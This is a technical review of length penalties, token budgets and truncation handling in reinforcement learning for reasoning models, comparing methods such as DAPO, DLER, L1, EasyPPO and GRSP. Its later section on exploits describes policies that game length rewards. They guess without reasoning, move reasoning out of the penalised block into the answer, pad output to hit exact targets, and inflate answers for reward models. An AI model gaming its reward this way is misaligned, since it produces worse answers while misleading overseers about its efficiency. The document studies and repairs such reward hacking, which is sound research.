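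Yuan and colleagues report that responses to logic problems were 40% shorter on average over the course of training, and that performance rose by 14 points. Responses to mathematics problems were 33% shorter, with performance unchanged. Because these averages cover all of training, they measure the saving in training compute and don't directly show how long the finished model's answers are.

Related methods turn the length penalty on or off based on accuracy. According to *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, Short-RL turns the penalty off when accuracy in a batch drops, and ASRR turns it on only after the policy reaches a target accuracy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes GRPO-λ, which applies the penalty prompt by prompt, only to the groups with the highest share of correct answers. All three methods use accuracy on the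 training problems, so they won't adjust the penalty if shorter reasoning does harm only on other kinds of task.

### Length rewards in developers' reports

Most of these formulas come from experiments on public models, but some developers have described the length rewards they used for their own. Moonshot AI did so for Kimi k1.5, and the phone maker vivo did so in the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025). BlueLM's length reward applies only to correct responses. The developers clip it to limit its size and adjust α during training, because a penalty that fades too quickly could destabilize the later stages. They credit the reward with a significant reduction in average length. Their published comparison can't isolate its contribution, because it compares BlueLM's accuracy at different token limits with that of other companies' models, which differ in many other ways.

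HMPO, from 2026, also comes from a company, the carmaker Li Auto, but its published results are for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models.

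## Token budgets, truncation and overlong answers

Every reinforcement learning run has a maximum response length, even if its reward has no length term. Because memory and time are limited, the trainer stops any rollout that reaches the maximum and scores what the policy has written so far. The truncated response usually has no final answer, so the checker marks it wrong. If a policy needs 18,000 tokens to solve a problem by a sound method but the limit is 16,000, its response gets no more reward than a wrong guess, and the update makes every step of the sound method less likely.

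A token limit acts as a length penalty that is zero up to the maximum and takes away the whole reward beyond it. If a share c of responses finish and a share m of the finished ones are correct, the average reward is c × m. The policy can raise this average by finishing more often or by answering better when it finishes. How the trainer treats truncated responses partly determines which it learns.

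### Punishing, dropping or warning

Most trainers penalize truncated responses as wrong answers. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives correct answers a reward of 1 and all others −1. It argues that penalizing truncated responses this way adds noise to the training signal, because sound reasoning can lose reward only for being long.

Overlong filtering gives the tokens in truncated responses zero weight in the loss, so the update neither encourages nor discourages those responses.

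A gradual penalty, which *DAPO* calls soft overlong punishment, starts before the limit. The trainer adds this term to the correctness reward:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0, & \mathrm{len}(y)\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}\\[2pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-\mathrm{len}(y)}{L_{\text{cache}}}, & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}<\mathrm{len}(y)\le L_{\max}\\[6pt] -1, & \mathrm{len}(y)>L_{\max}\end{cases}$$

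L_max is the token limit, and L_cache is the width of the penalty zone below it. With the published settings of 20,480 and 4,096 tokens, the zone begins at 16,384. A response of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the zone and receives a penalty of 0.5.

| Length in tokens | Length term | Total if correct | Total if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 17,408 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
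| 18,432 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 19,456 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −1.75 |
| 20,480 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

A correct answer within the limit never scores below 0, so it always scores higher than a wrong one. The policy also gets a signal to shorten its responses before they start failing. Wrong answers are also penalized for length, which can cause problems in groups where every answer is wrong. The full DAPO method avoids this with dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong and samples new prompts to replace them.

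In the reported results, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with ordinary GRPO scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, with each problem attempted 32 times. Overlong filtering raised the score to 36%, a change to the update rule raised it to 38%, and the gradual penalty raised it to 41%. Two further changes brought it to 50%. Each technique was added to the previous ones, so the 3 points credited to the penalty may depend on what was already in place. If filtering was still active, for example, the penalty could only have affected responses that finished inside the zone.

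### Why dropping responses can reward not finishing

Filtering out unfinished responses avoids the noise from punishing incomplete reasoning, but it can also remove the incentive to finish. Suppose one policy finishes 90% of its responses and gets 60% of those right, for an overall accuracy of 54%. Another finishes only 50% and gets 80% of those right, for an overall accuracy of 40%. A trainer who looks only at finished responses would prefer the second policy, despite its lower overall accuracy.

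Whether the update also favors finishing depends on the baseline, the average reward subtracted from each rollout's reward. Suppose that in a GRPO group of eight rollouts, four hit the limit, three finish with correct answers and one finishes with a wrong answer. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and all other rollouts get 0. If the trainer drops the truncated rollouts from the loss but still counts them in the group's mean, the baseline is 0.375. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +0.625 and the wrong one has −0.375. These add up to +1.5, so on balance the update reinforces finishing. If the trainer also leaves the truncated rollouts out of the mean, the baseline is 0.75. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +0.25 and the wrong one has −0.75. These add up to zero, so the update does not reinforce finishing in itself.

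Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, prove a corresponding result for PPO. PPO gets its baseline from a critic, a second model that learns to predict the reward a response will earn. The usual name for the policy in this setup is the actor. If the trainer filters truncated responses out of the critic's training as well as the actor's, an accurate critic predicts the average reward of completed responses only. The policy update then follows the gradient of

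$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid s, C]$$

where s is the prompt and C is the event that the response finishes. The probability of finishing doesn't appear in this objective. If the trainer filters only the actor's updates, the expected update becomes

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,C]+\big(V_{\text{filt}}-V_{\text{full}}\big)\,\nabla\log P(C\mid s)$$

V_filt is the average reward of completed responses, and V_full is the average over all responses. For the policy that finishes half its responses and gets 80% of those right, V_filt is 0.8 and V_full is 0.4. The second term then has a weight of 0.4 and pushes the policy toward finishing its responses. This weight shrinks as truncation becomes rare, because the two averages converge.

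This analysis treats the whole response as one action and leaves out parts of the real algorithm, but the experimental results are consistent with it. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 open-ended programming problems that award partial scores, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they filtered both actor and critic, the average reward of completed responses rose, but the share of truncated responses approached 100%, so the overall reward stayed low. A developer who tracked only completed responses would have seen steady improvement. Without filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Filtering only the actor gave the highest overall reward and the least truncation of the three, though truncation still spiked near step 160.

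On mathematics, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, filtering for both the actor and the critic again increased truncation and lowered scores. Actor-only filtering also failed there, matching unfiltered training at first and then collapsing. The table shows the best validation scores for unfiltered PPO, actor-only filtering, and the complete EasyPPO method, which adds two changes to the critic's training.

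| Task | Unfiltered PPO | Actor-only filtering | EasyPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (FrontierCS) | 12.9 | 13.9 | 14.8 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 64.1 | 60.7 | 65.5 |
| Multi-turn search (Search-R1) | 39.5 | 41.7 | 43.2 |

EasyPPO makes two changes to address noise in the rewards. Some prompts yield almost the same reward every time, while others yield very different ones, partly because some of their responses hit the token limit. The noisy prompts produce larger errors, which dominate the critic's updates. EasyPPO therefore divides each prompt's weight by the standard deviation of its rewards, and it trains the critic on smaller batches so that an extreme value affects fewer responses.

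These best scores come from one run per method and task, so the 1.4-point lead over unfiltered PPO in mathematics means little. The evidence on stability is somewhat better, because Zhou and colleagues ran EasyPPO and actor-only filtering three times each on the programming task. Two of the actor-only filtering runs collapsed, and none of the EasyPPO runs did.

*VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared filtering with the gradual penalty on CountDown, a number puzzle, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and keeping the rest of the DAPO method. Neither technique helped. Filtering produced the longest responses, probably because dropped responses incurred no penalty. The gradual penalty produced the shortest, which the researchers think limited the policy's exploration.

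The settings may explain part of the penalty's poor result. The penalty zone was 2,048 tokens wide, and the main experiments had a limit of 3,072 tokens. If the zone lay within that limit, the penalty began at 1,024 tokens and covered two thirds of the permitted length, compared with one fifth in the original DAPO runs.

He and colleagues propose to keep truncated responses in the update but give them less influence. The gradient from a response, which is the change it would make to the policy, is a sum over its tokens and gets noisier as the response gets longer. In VL Norm, response i has the weight

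$$x_i=\frac1M\cdot\frac{L_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j L_j^{-\alpha}}$$

where L_i is its length and M is a constant. With α = 1, a 1,000-token response has three times the weight of a 3,000-token one. GRPO's standard loss has the same ratio, but its weights also shrink as all responses get longer, which slows learning late in training. VL Norm keeps their sum fixed. Combined with dynamic sampling and the modified update rule, it reached 91.3% on the puzzle, while the compared DAPO version reached 86.6%.

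The claim that these weights introduce no bias depends on length being unrelated to the gradient. This assumption is doubtful when long responses are wrong more often, as they must be if many of them hit the limit. Like GRPO, VL Norm also penalizes each token less in long wrong answers than in short ones.

### Truncation as the only penalty

*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses truncation deliberately to shorten responses, whereas the methods so far try to limit its harm. The reward is 1 for a correct answer within 4,000 tokens and 0 otherwise. Earlier attempts to shorten responses this way had lost accuracy, which the NVIDIA team argues was due to poor optimization rather than the penalty. They trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek models on 40,000 competition problems and identified three faults.

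One problem is noise in the advantages. The 7-billion-parameter model's responses to the 2024 AIME averaged over 13,000 tokens before training, so a limit of 4,000 turned many potentially correct responses into failures. Across a sample of training prompts, the variance was 0.40 with a 4,000-token limit and 0.29 with a 16,000-token limit. DLER still subtracts each group's mean reward, but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's. On the AIME, accuracy kept falling under ordinary GRPO, but with batch-level division it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3 points higher at a similar length.

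The comparison supports the change, but the accompanying proof doesn't explain it. The proof relies on the average reciprocal of the group's standard deviation growing with the noise, but it shrinks. A simpler explanation is that dividing by the group's standard deviation inflates the advantage of rare successes. If one rollout of 16 finishes correctly, the standard deviation is only 0.24, and that rollout gets an advantage of 3.9. When most responses hit the limit, such groups are common, and the successful rollout may just have been unusually short.

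Another fault is a collapse in entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. GRPO clips each update, meaning it stops reinforcing a token once its probability has grown by a set factor, often 1.2. As *DAPO* points out, this barely restricts a token with a probability of 0.9, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Liu and colleagues found that clipping affected only about 1% of tokens, but many were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. When they adopted DAPO's remedy and raised the factor to 1.28, entropy recovered after an initial drop.

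The remaining problem is a shortage of informative prompts. Early in training, all 16 rollouts failed for nearly half of the prompts, mostly because they exceeded the token limit. Later, all 16 succeeded for about 40% of prompts. DLER uses dynamic sampling to replace both kinds of prompt. With this step, average response length fell quickly and then grew back toward the limit, instead of settling at about 2,000 tokens, half the permitted length.

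Liu and colleagues say the easy prompts had taught the policy to be too brief. This can't be the direct cause, because when all the answers in a group get the same reward, none of them is reinforced. But replacing these prompts gives each update more problems that the policy sometimes fails, and some of those may need the extra tokens.

The table gives accuracy and average response length before and after training. Both versions had a limit of 32,000 tokens in testing, so the original models had room to finish their answers.

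| Test | 1.5B before | 1.5B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 84.3%, 5,500 | 87.0%, 1,652 | 93.6%, 3,999 | 94.2%, 1,634 |
| AIME 2024 | 29.8%, 16,916 | 34.4%, 3,551 | 55.4%, 13,241 | 55.6%, 3,230 |
| AMC | 62.0%, 10,967 | 70.5%, 2,537 | 82.9%, 7,461 | 84.4%, 2,512 |
| Minerva | 38.4%, 7,494 | 43.6%, 2,029 | 49.8%, 5,199 | 53.9%, 2,058 |
| Olympiad | 44.1%, 11,620 | 48.3%, 2,563 | 58.2%, 8,837 | 60.5%, 2,592 |

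On average, responses became 77% shorter for the smaller model and 69% shorter for the larger one, which Liu and colleagues summarize as over 70%. Accuracy rose on every test, which is strong evidence that most of the removed text was unnecessary for these models. The limit may still have made the accuracy gains smaller, because reinforcement learning on 40,000 problems can raise accuracy by itself. A fairer comparison would be with the same training under a much higher limit.

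Three more elaborate length penalties, tested within the same training method, led to different compromises between accuracy and length, but none was clearly better than truncation on both. Training with truncation also takes less compute, because rollouts stop at 4,000 tokens.

The recipe worked less well on a stronger model. Nemotron-8B, trained with a limit of 6,000 tokens, wrote 54% fewer tokens on average, but its AIME accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5% and its MATH accuracy from 95.4% to 95.0%. Liu and colleagues blame the public training problems, which may be too easy for such a model. The limit could also have removed reasoning that the model needed, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. They recovered the AIME accuracy by adding only the largest quarter of the parameter changes, multiplied by 0.7, to the original model. Responses were then 46% shorter than the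 original model's.

Short responses also make it faster to generate many attempts at once. On the AIME, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 83.3% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, which took 221 seconds per problem. The DLER version needed 256 attempts to reach the same figure, but took only 85 seconds. Liu and colleagues present this as a gain in efficiency. It does shorten the user's wait, but at the average lengths in the table, 256 short attempts use almost four times as many tokens as 16 long ones. With 16 attempts per problem, the DLER version solved 75.2% at least once, about 8 points less than the original, although its average attempt was as accurate. A correct attempt is also useful only if somebody can recognize it.

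### Budgets stated in the prompt

A fixed limit applies to every prompt and never appears in the text, so the policy has to infer it from failures. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the budget in the prompt instead. They appended an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each problem, with a random target between 100 and 4,000. The exact-target reward is

$$R=\mathbf 1\{y\text{ correct}\}-\alpha\,\big|n_{\text{target}}-\mathrm{len}(y)\big|$$

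with α = 0.0003. If the target is 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of 1,000 earns 1 and one of 2,000 earns 0.7. A wrong answer of exactly 1,000 earns 0. Missing by more than 3,333 tokens costs more than a correct answer is worth, although few responses can miss by that much when the trainer cuts them all off at about 4,000.

Wrong answers also get more reward for hitting the target length, so when every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO trains the policy only to match that length. This is less of a problem than with an ordinary length penalty, because the reward pushes lengths toward a stated target rather than toward zero. But the policy loses reward if it solves the problem and stops before reaching the target, so it may pad its answer.

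A second reward treats the number as a maximum:

$$R=\mathbf 1\{y\text{ correct}\}\cdot\mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n_{\text{target}}-\mathrm{len}(y))+\delta,\;0,\;1\big),\qquad \delta=0.5$$

The clip function replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The table shows both rewards for correct answers with a budget of 2,000 tokens, assuming α is also 0.0003 in the second reward.

| Length of correct answer | Exact-target reward | Maximum-length reward |
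|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | 0.49 | 1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2,000 tokens | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 3,800 tokens | 0.46 | 0 |

The maximum-length reward favors shorter correct answers even well within the budget, since a correct answer that uses the whole budget earns only half the reward. A correct answer that runs slightly over budget still earns more than a wrong one, which always earns 0. Aggarwal and Welleck say that GRPO needs a gradual penalty like this to learn from. DLER's results suggest that a hard cutoff can also work, at least when some rollouts in each group finish before the cutoff.

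Training started from DeepScaleR's 1.5-billion-parameter model and ran for 700 steps with the exact-target reward, then for another 120 steps with both kinds of instruction. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, the trained models were 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than s1, which uses no further training and cuts reasoning off at the budget or inserts the word "Wait" to prolong it. The exact-target model was about 1 point less accurate than a version of DeepScaleR trained with a 4,000-token limit and no stated budget, mainly because it did worse on the AIME. The maximum-length model matched that version.

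This is good evidence that training a model to fit a budget works better than cutting off one that wasn't trained for it. Some useful reasoning also remains under short budgets. At about 700 tokens per answer, the maximum-length model averaged 46.2% on four mathematics tests, compared with 41.0% for the ordinary chat model from which its family was derived.

Length control was roughly accurate on mathematics, the kind of problem used in training, and much less reliable elsewhere. The average length on mathematics was within about 3% of the target, but long and short responses cancel out in that figure. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was 18%, and further training reduced it to 10% with almost no change in the average. The average error was about 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge, where questions rarely need thousands of tokens.

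*HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), a report by the South Korean company NAVER Cloud on its reasoning model, describes a separate training stage for controlling the length of reasoning. This stage comes after training on checked answers and before reinforcement learning from human feedback. The last stage may use a learned reward that favours longer or shorter responses, which could undo some of the length control. A developer who trains in this order should check again at the end that the model keeps to its token budgets.

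### Budgets across problems and turns

One budget can also cover several problems. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave the policy three mathematics problems in one prompt and 5,120 tokens for all of them. The reward combines the share of correct answers with a check of their format and has no length term. If the policy uses 4,000 tokens on the first problem, it has 1,120 left for the other two and may not reach the third.

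An equal split would allow about 1,700 tokens per problem. Sharing the budget lets the policy save tokens on an easy problem and use them on a hard one, without the trainer having to estimate which problems are hard. Yang and colleagues did use difficulty estimates to balance the groups before training, and they randomized the order of the problems because the last one is the most likely to be truncated. The reward is coarse because one score covers the whole response. An efficient solution to the first problem gets less credit if the policy fails the third.

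They then tested the models on single problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The table gives accuracy and average length.

| Test | 1.5B before | 1.5B after | 4B before | 4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 40.0%, 8,482 | 33.3%, 3,173 | 70.0%, 20,773 | 83.3%, 17,498 |
| AMC 2023 | 85.0%, 5,713 | 87.5%, 2,637 | 97.5%, 10,457 | 100%, 7,128 |
| Minerva | 43.4%, 5,413 | 48.5%, 2,494 | 66.2%, 4,576 | 68.4%, 3,338 |
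| MATH-500 | 91.4%, 3,099 | 87.6%, 1,868 | 97.0%, 5,136 | 97.4%, 3,713 |
| Olympiad | 62.1%, 7,017 | 62.9%, 2,969 | 83.3%, 13,069 | 85.2%, 10,717 |

The shorter style carried over to single problems, where the shared budget no longer applied. The smaller model lost accuracy on two of the five tests, although Yang and colleagues call the result a "free lunch" and say that accuracy was consistently maintained or improved. Its loss of 6.7 points on the AIME is only two problems, and the larger model's gain of 13.3 points is only four, so neither means much. The smaller model's loss of 3.8 points on MATH-500 is harder to dismiss because it represents 19 of 500 problems. That model also shortened its responses far more than the larger one, so the loss of accuracy may be linked to the stronger compression.

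Putting several problems in one prompt can also save tokens after training. Ordinary models already write less per problem this way, but their accuracy drops quickly. With four AIME problems in a prompt, the trained model used 75% fewer tokens than the untrained one and was more accurate.

Another way to adapt the budget is to set a separate limit for each problem, as Liu and colleagues did in a second, 150-step stage of DLER. The limit was 2,000 tokens for problems that the policy solved at least about half the time, and 4,000 for the rest. Average length fell by another 15% for the smaller model and 10% for the larger one. Accuracy stayed within about 2 points on every test, although the larger model's AIME score fell from 55.6% to 53.9%. These reductions in length are small compared with those of the first stage, and a tighter limit on easy problems only makes sense if the estimate of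 difficulty is right. A problem can also cross the threshold because the policy has found a lucky shortcut, and the lower limit would then discourage the full solution.

When an agent works over several turns, a cutoff can waste its earlier actions as well as its reasoning. In the search task that Zhou and colleagues used, the policy issues queries and reads the results before answering, with a response limit of 4,096 tokens. Unfiltered PPO and actor-only filtering both improved at first and later fell to nearly zero on all seven sets of test questions, while EasyPPO stayed stable. Zhou and colleagues measured truncation only in the programming and mathematics tasks, so something other than the limit could have caused the collapse in search. The share of an agent's episodes that end at the limit is worth tracking separately from the score of those that finish, because the two diverged widely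 in the programming experiment.

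## How models exploit length rewards and penalties

A length reward depends on a token count, which a policy can often change without reasoning more efficiently. For example, it can guess instead of reasoning, or continue its reasoning in a part of the response that the penalty doesn't cover. The reward rises and the measured length moves in the intended direction, but the answers get worse or take as much computation as before.

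### Answers without reasoning

Under a fixed cost per token, dropping the reasoning pays if the saved tokens are worth more than the lost accuracy. Suppose that reasoning takes L_r tokens and gives a correct answer with probability p_r, while a guess takes L_g tokens and is correct with probability p_g. With a cost of λ per token, guessing earns more on average whenever

$$\lambda\,(L_r-L_g) > p_r-p_g$$

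On a multiple-choice question with four options, reasoning might take 3,000 tokens and succeed 90% of the time, while a guess takes 50 tokens and succeeds 25% of the time. Guessing has the higher expected reward once the per-token penalty λ exceeds 0.65/2,950, or about 0.00022. On a harder question where reasoning takes just as long but succeeds only 40% of the time, the threshold falls to about 0.00005. When reasoning lengths are equal, a rising penalty therefore makes the policy switch to guessing on hard questions first.

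The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) documents such a collapse from start to finish. The system uses a shopper's recent activity in a shopping app to predict their next search. The policy writes a short rationale and then a search query. Many queries could be reasonable, so the reward starts from a quality score between 0 and 1. The score combines agreement with the shopper's actual search, support from the recorded activity, and an AI judge's verdict.

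One run subtracted a fixed penalty for the length of the rationale, regardless of the query's quality. The table compares its final policy with those trained on other rewards. Hard failures are outputs such as empty queries or queries that name products unsupported by the shopper's activity.

| Reward | Query quality | Hard failures | Responses with a rationale | Median rationale in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
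| Baseline policy | 65.5% | 8.5% | 92.0% | 52 |
| Quality only | 73.2% | 3.6% | 97.0% | 62 |
| Quality minus a length penalty | 64.8% | 10.5% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Penalty only on good responses over a fixed budget | 74.0% | 3.0% | 97.4% | 42 |
| Full method | 78.6% | 1.6% | 98.5% | 14 |

The simple penalty looked successful at first. Partway through training, the median rationale was 6 tokens long, 90% shorter than in the quality-only run, and quality was 72.8%, less than half a point lower than in that run. With further training, the policy almost entirely stopped writing rationales, and quality fell below the baseline's.

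The judge rated the final queries higher than the baseline for expression (0.81 compared with 0.71) but lower for how well they fitted the shopper's activity (0.39 compared with 0.63). This matches the report's explanation that a policy can save tokens by guessing a popular query without using the input. A scorer that gave more weight to fluent wording might not have detected the decline in relevance.

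At one point during the early phase, the policy's rationale was a single token. Replacing that token with a random one hardly changed the results, so the token carried no information about the shopper. Deleting it, however, lowered quality by 11 points and raised hard failures by almost 16 points. The report concludes that the token served as a boundary between the model's internal processing and its answer. The length penalty favored dropping even this token, which may explain part of the final decline. But deleting a token from a policy that relies on it is harsher than training the policy to do without it, so the two declines aren't directly comparable.

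The repair makes any credit for brevity depend on quality. A response qualifies for length comparison only if its quality score exceeds a threshold and it has no hard failure, and the prompt needs at least two such responses. The budget B is a low quantile of their lengths, so it adapts to each prompt. In the full method, a qualifying response with quality Q and a rationale of L tokens earns

$$R=Q\,e^{-\lambda C},\qquad C=\frac{\max(0,\,L-B)}{B}$$

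Suppose two responses have a quality of 0.8, with rationales of 60 and 30 tokens, and a guess has a quality of 0.6 with no rationale. A simple penalty of 0.005 per token gives rewards of 0.50, 0.65 and 0.60, so the guess beats the longer good response. With a quality threshold of 0.7, a budget of 30 tokens and λ = 0.2, the rewards are 0.65, 0.80 and 0.60, and both good responses beat the guess. The multiplication alone doesn't guarantee this order, because at λ = 0.5 the longer response would earn only 0.49. The full method therefore also checks whether the length term has reversed a clear difference in quality, and uses quality alone for that group if it can't preserve the order.

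Most of the recovery came from the quality condition. With a fixed budget and no other change, it raised quality by 9.2 points over the collapsed policy. The later additions shortened the rationale further and raised quality to 78.6%. The same AI judge appears to have supplied both the training reward and the final ratings, so part of that last gain may come from learning what the judge scores highly. This can't explain the collapse, because quality fell on the same measure used to train the policy.

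In *When Rewards Disagree*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a similar risk for models that answer questions about videos. Their model first lists the events it sees and then reasons about them. With a weak length penalty, it may list an event for every second of video, while a strong one can teach it to be brief before it is accurate, so it leaves out events it needs. They train the model to list evidence before they introduce the length reward. They also recompute the weights of accuracy, format and length for each group of rollouts. Models trained this way used 13% to 39% fewer tokens than those trained with carefully tuned fixed weights, at competitive accuracy.

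### Shorter steps instead of less text

A penalty can also destabilize training without making responses short. Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping*, argue that once responses pass a certain length, the penalty outweighs the correctness reward and training gradually collapses. They show no such run for an ordinary token penalty, but they did measure a collapse under one version of their own method, which penalizes segments of reasoning instead of tokens.

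The method, called GRSP, starts a new segment wherever a keyword typical of a new step appears, and sorts the segments into five groups by length. The reward is

$$R'=R-\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{5}w_k\,\frac{n_k-\mathrm{mean}(n_k)}{\mathrm{std}(n_k)}$$

where R is the correctness reward and n_k is the number of segments in length group k. The mean and standard deviation cover the rollouts for the same prompt. By default, the weight w_k falls from 1.2 for the shortest segments to 1.0 for the longest.

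When Song and colleagues reversed the weights, so that long segments were penalized more, accuracy and response length at first rose faster than with the default weights. Then accuracy collapsed as the segments became very short. The responses had grown long and the policy failed to compress them effectively afterwards, so the collapse was not caused by premature answers. A trainer who watched only for a sudden drop in response length could have missed the problem. With the default weights, accuracy rose more steadily and the segments gradually became longer.

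Song and colleagues conclude that the reversed weights pushed the policy to break its reasoning into ever shorter steps. The evidence for this is limited, because the two sets of weights differ by at most 20% for any length group and α is only 0.005. The collapse occurred with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, but not with GRPO. A small difference in the reward may have been enough to collapse a run that was already unstable.

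Their comparison with other penalties shows more clearly what happens to segments. It includes O1-Pruner and LCPO, which both compare a response's length with a reference length. The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with REINFORCE, averaged over three mathematics tests.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Segments per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 3,513 | 26.7 |
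| O1-Pruner | 62.6% | 3,477 | 52.0 |
| LCPO | 63.9% | 5,009 | 142.1 |
| GRSP | 64.7% | 3,477 | 21.1 |

O1-Pruner saved 1% of the tokens, and LCPO made responses 43% longer. Both policies switched steps far more often than the policy trained without a penalty. Song and colleagues suggest that a token penalty interferes with learning from correctness, so the policy moves quickly through many short steps to preserve accuracy.

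GRSP reduced the number of segments by 21% but the number of tokens by only 1%. The policy had mostly learned to write longer segments, which satisfies a penalty on segment count without shortening the text much. Token use fell by 5% on the hardest test but rose by 13% on the easiest. Accuracy stayed almost the same.

A policy could also evade a keyword count by dropping the keyword but keeping the unnecessary step. Song and colleagues also tried placing segment boundaries where the model's confidence in its next token dips, which gave almost the same accuracy and length. A trainer could test for evasion directly by recounting the keyword-trained policy's segments by confidence.

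### Reasoning that moves into the answer

Many reasoning models write their reasoning in a marked block and then give an answer. A length penalty that covers only the block doesn't discourage long answers. In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) used such a penalty to shorten reasoning so that models could run on phones. The policy quickly learned to close the block early and continue the same lengthy reasoning in the answer.

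The measured reasoning became shorter, but the phone still had to generate the tokens that had moved outside the reasoning block. Although Bondarenko and colleagues don't report how often this happened or how many tokens moved, the incentive is clear. A policy that needs 3,000 tokens to solve a problem can write 200 inside the block and 2,800 after it, avoiding 93% of the penalty with no loss of accuracy.

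Their repair counts every token in the response. Each prompt states a budget B of between 1,000 and 6,000 tokens, and the reward is the product of correctness and a length factor:

$$R=\mathbf 1\{y\text{ correct}\}\cdot\begin{cases}1, & L\le(1-m)B\\[2pt] \dfrac{(1+m)B-L}{2mB}, & (1-m)B<L\le(1+m)B\\[6pt] 0, & L>(1+m)B\end{cases}$$

L is the total length and m sets the width of the zone in which the reward declines. Moving a token from the reasoning to the answer no longer changes L, so the policy gains nothing by closing the reasoning block early. Bondarenko and colleagues report that this stopped the exploit. The policy also kept using the block properly, although the final reward gave no credit for format.

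They tested the policy on MATH-500 under several limits. When a response reached one of the four lower limits, they cut it off and prompted the model for an immediate answer.

| Token limit | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34% | 62% |
| 2,000 | 57% | 78% |
| 4,000 | 73% | 85% |
| 6,000 | 83% | 90% |
| 32,000 | 95% | 92% |

With a maximum of 6,000 tokens, the trained model's responses were shorter by a factor of about 2.4. The limits in these tests apply to everything the model writes, so it could not have made these gains by moving reasoning into the answer. It had learned to reach its answer in fewer tokens. When the limit was generous, the trained model solved 15 fewer of the 500 problems, a drop of three points in accuracy.

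If the penalty counts total length, the policy can meet the length budget by cutting the explanation that the user reads. A checker that evaluates only the final result would not detect this. Where the explanation matters, a trainer can score it separately or set a minimum length for it.

The answer can also grow because the reward favors long answers. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen base models on mathematics and science questions together with general requests such as writing and conversation. A reward model scored the answers to the general requests from −5 to 5. Without a length penalty, the 8-billion-parameter model's answers to these requests grew rapidly, while its reasoning stayed about the same length.

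Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of reward models to favor longer answers. The reward model received only the request and the answer, so it could not reward the reasoning for its length. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which trains models to reason before choosing the better of two responses, also removes the reasoning from those responses before training. It instructs the model not to favor a response for its length, but this may not eliminate the preference. When a reward model receives only the answer, reasoning can increase the reward only by improving the answer, though extra text in the answer may increase it directly.

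Zeng and colleagues added two penalties. One starts when the answer is 512 tokens longer than the reasoning and reaches its maximum of 1 when the difference is 2,048 tokens. The other applies to answers of more than 1,024 tokens, at 0.00025 per token up to a maximum of about 1. They subtracted twice the sum of the two penalties from the reward.

With these penalties, the lengths of the reasoning and the answer rose together, and the answers were shorter than without the penalties. This comparison covers only length, so it doesn't show whether the added reasoning improved the answers. The first penalty creates an incentive to pad the reasoning. For example, if a 2,500-token answer follows 500 tokens of reasoning, the doubled penalties total about 3.2 points. Adding 1,500 tokens of reasoning lowers the total to 1.25, even if those tokens contribute nothing.

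Training on general requests alone seems to have led the model to inflate its text despite the length penalties. Its reasoning and answers grew sharply after about 50 steps, and Zeng and colleagues stopped the run at around 150. They call this reward hacking, because the text got longer without substantive reasoning. When the training data also included mathematics and science, the growth was gradual, probably because those questions have checked answers and useless reasoning doesn't produce correct ones.

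A fixed cap on the text after the reasoning block would limit the answer's length without rewarding extra reasoning. It would suit questions with short answers better than requests for an essay or a program, where most of the useful text belongs in the answer. The whole response would also need a limit, or the policy could write more before closing the block.

### Padding to an exact target

A reward for hitting an exact token count can encourage filler. Aggarwal and Welleck's exact-target reward subtracts 0.0003 for each token above or below the target, so a correct 600-token answer to a prompt with a 1,000-token target receives 0.88. The policy can raise this to 1 by adding 400 tokens of any kind.

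The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* warns that a policy trained to hit an exact length can fill its budget with repetition. Bondarenko and colleagues reject exact targets because a trainer would have to know in advance how much reasoning each problem needs. Neither team measured padding under an exact target, so these arguments rest on the incentives such a target creates. Exact targets are easier to defend when the user requests a specific length, such as a 500-word summary, although the policy should then reach it with useful material.

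Both teams use a reward that is constant below a length limit. The table compares the exact-target reward with Bondarenko and colleagues' reward for correct answers, given a budget of 1,000 tokens and an example value of m = 0.2.

| Length of correct answer | Exact target | Flat below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens | 0.88 | 1 |
| 800 tokens | 0.94 | 1 |
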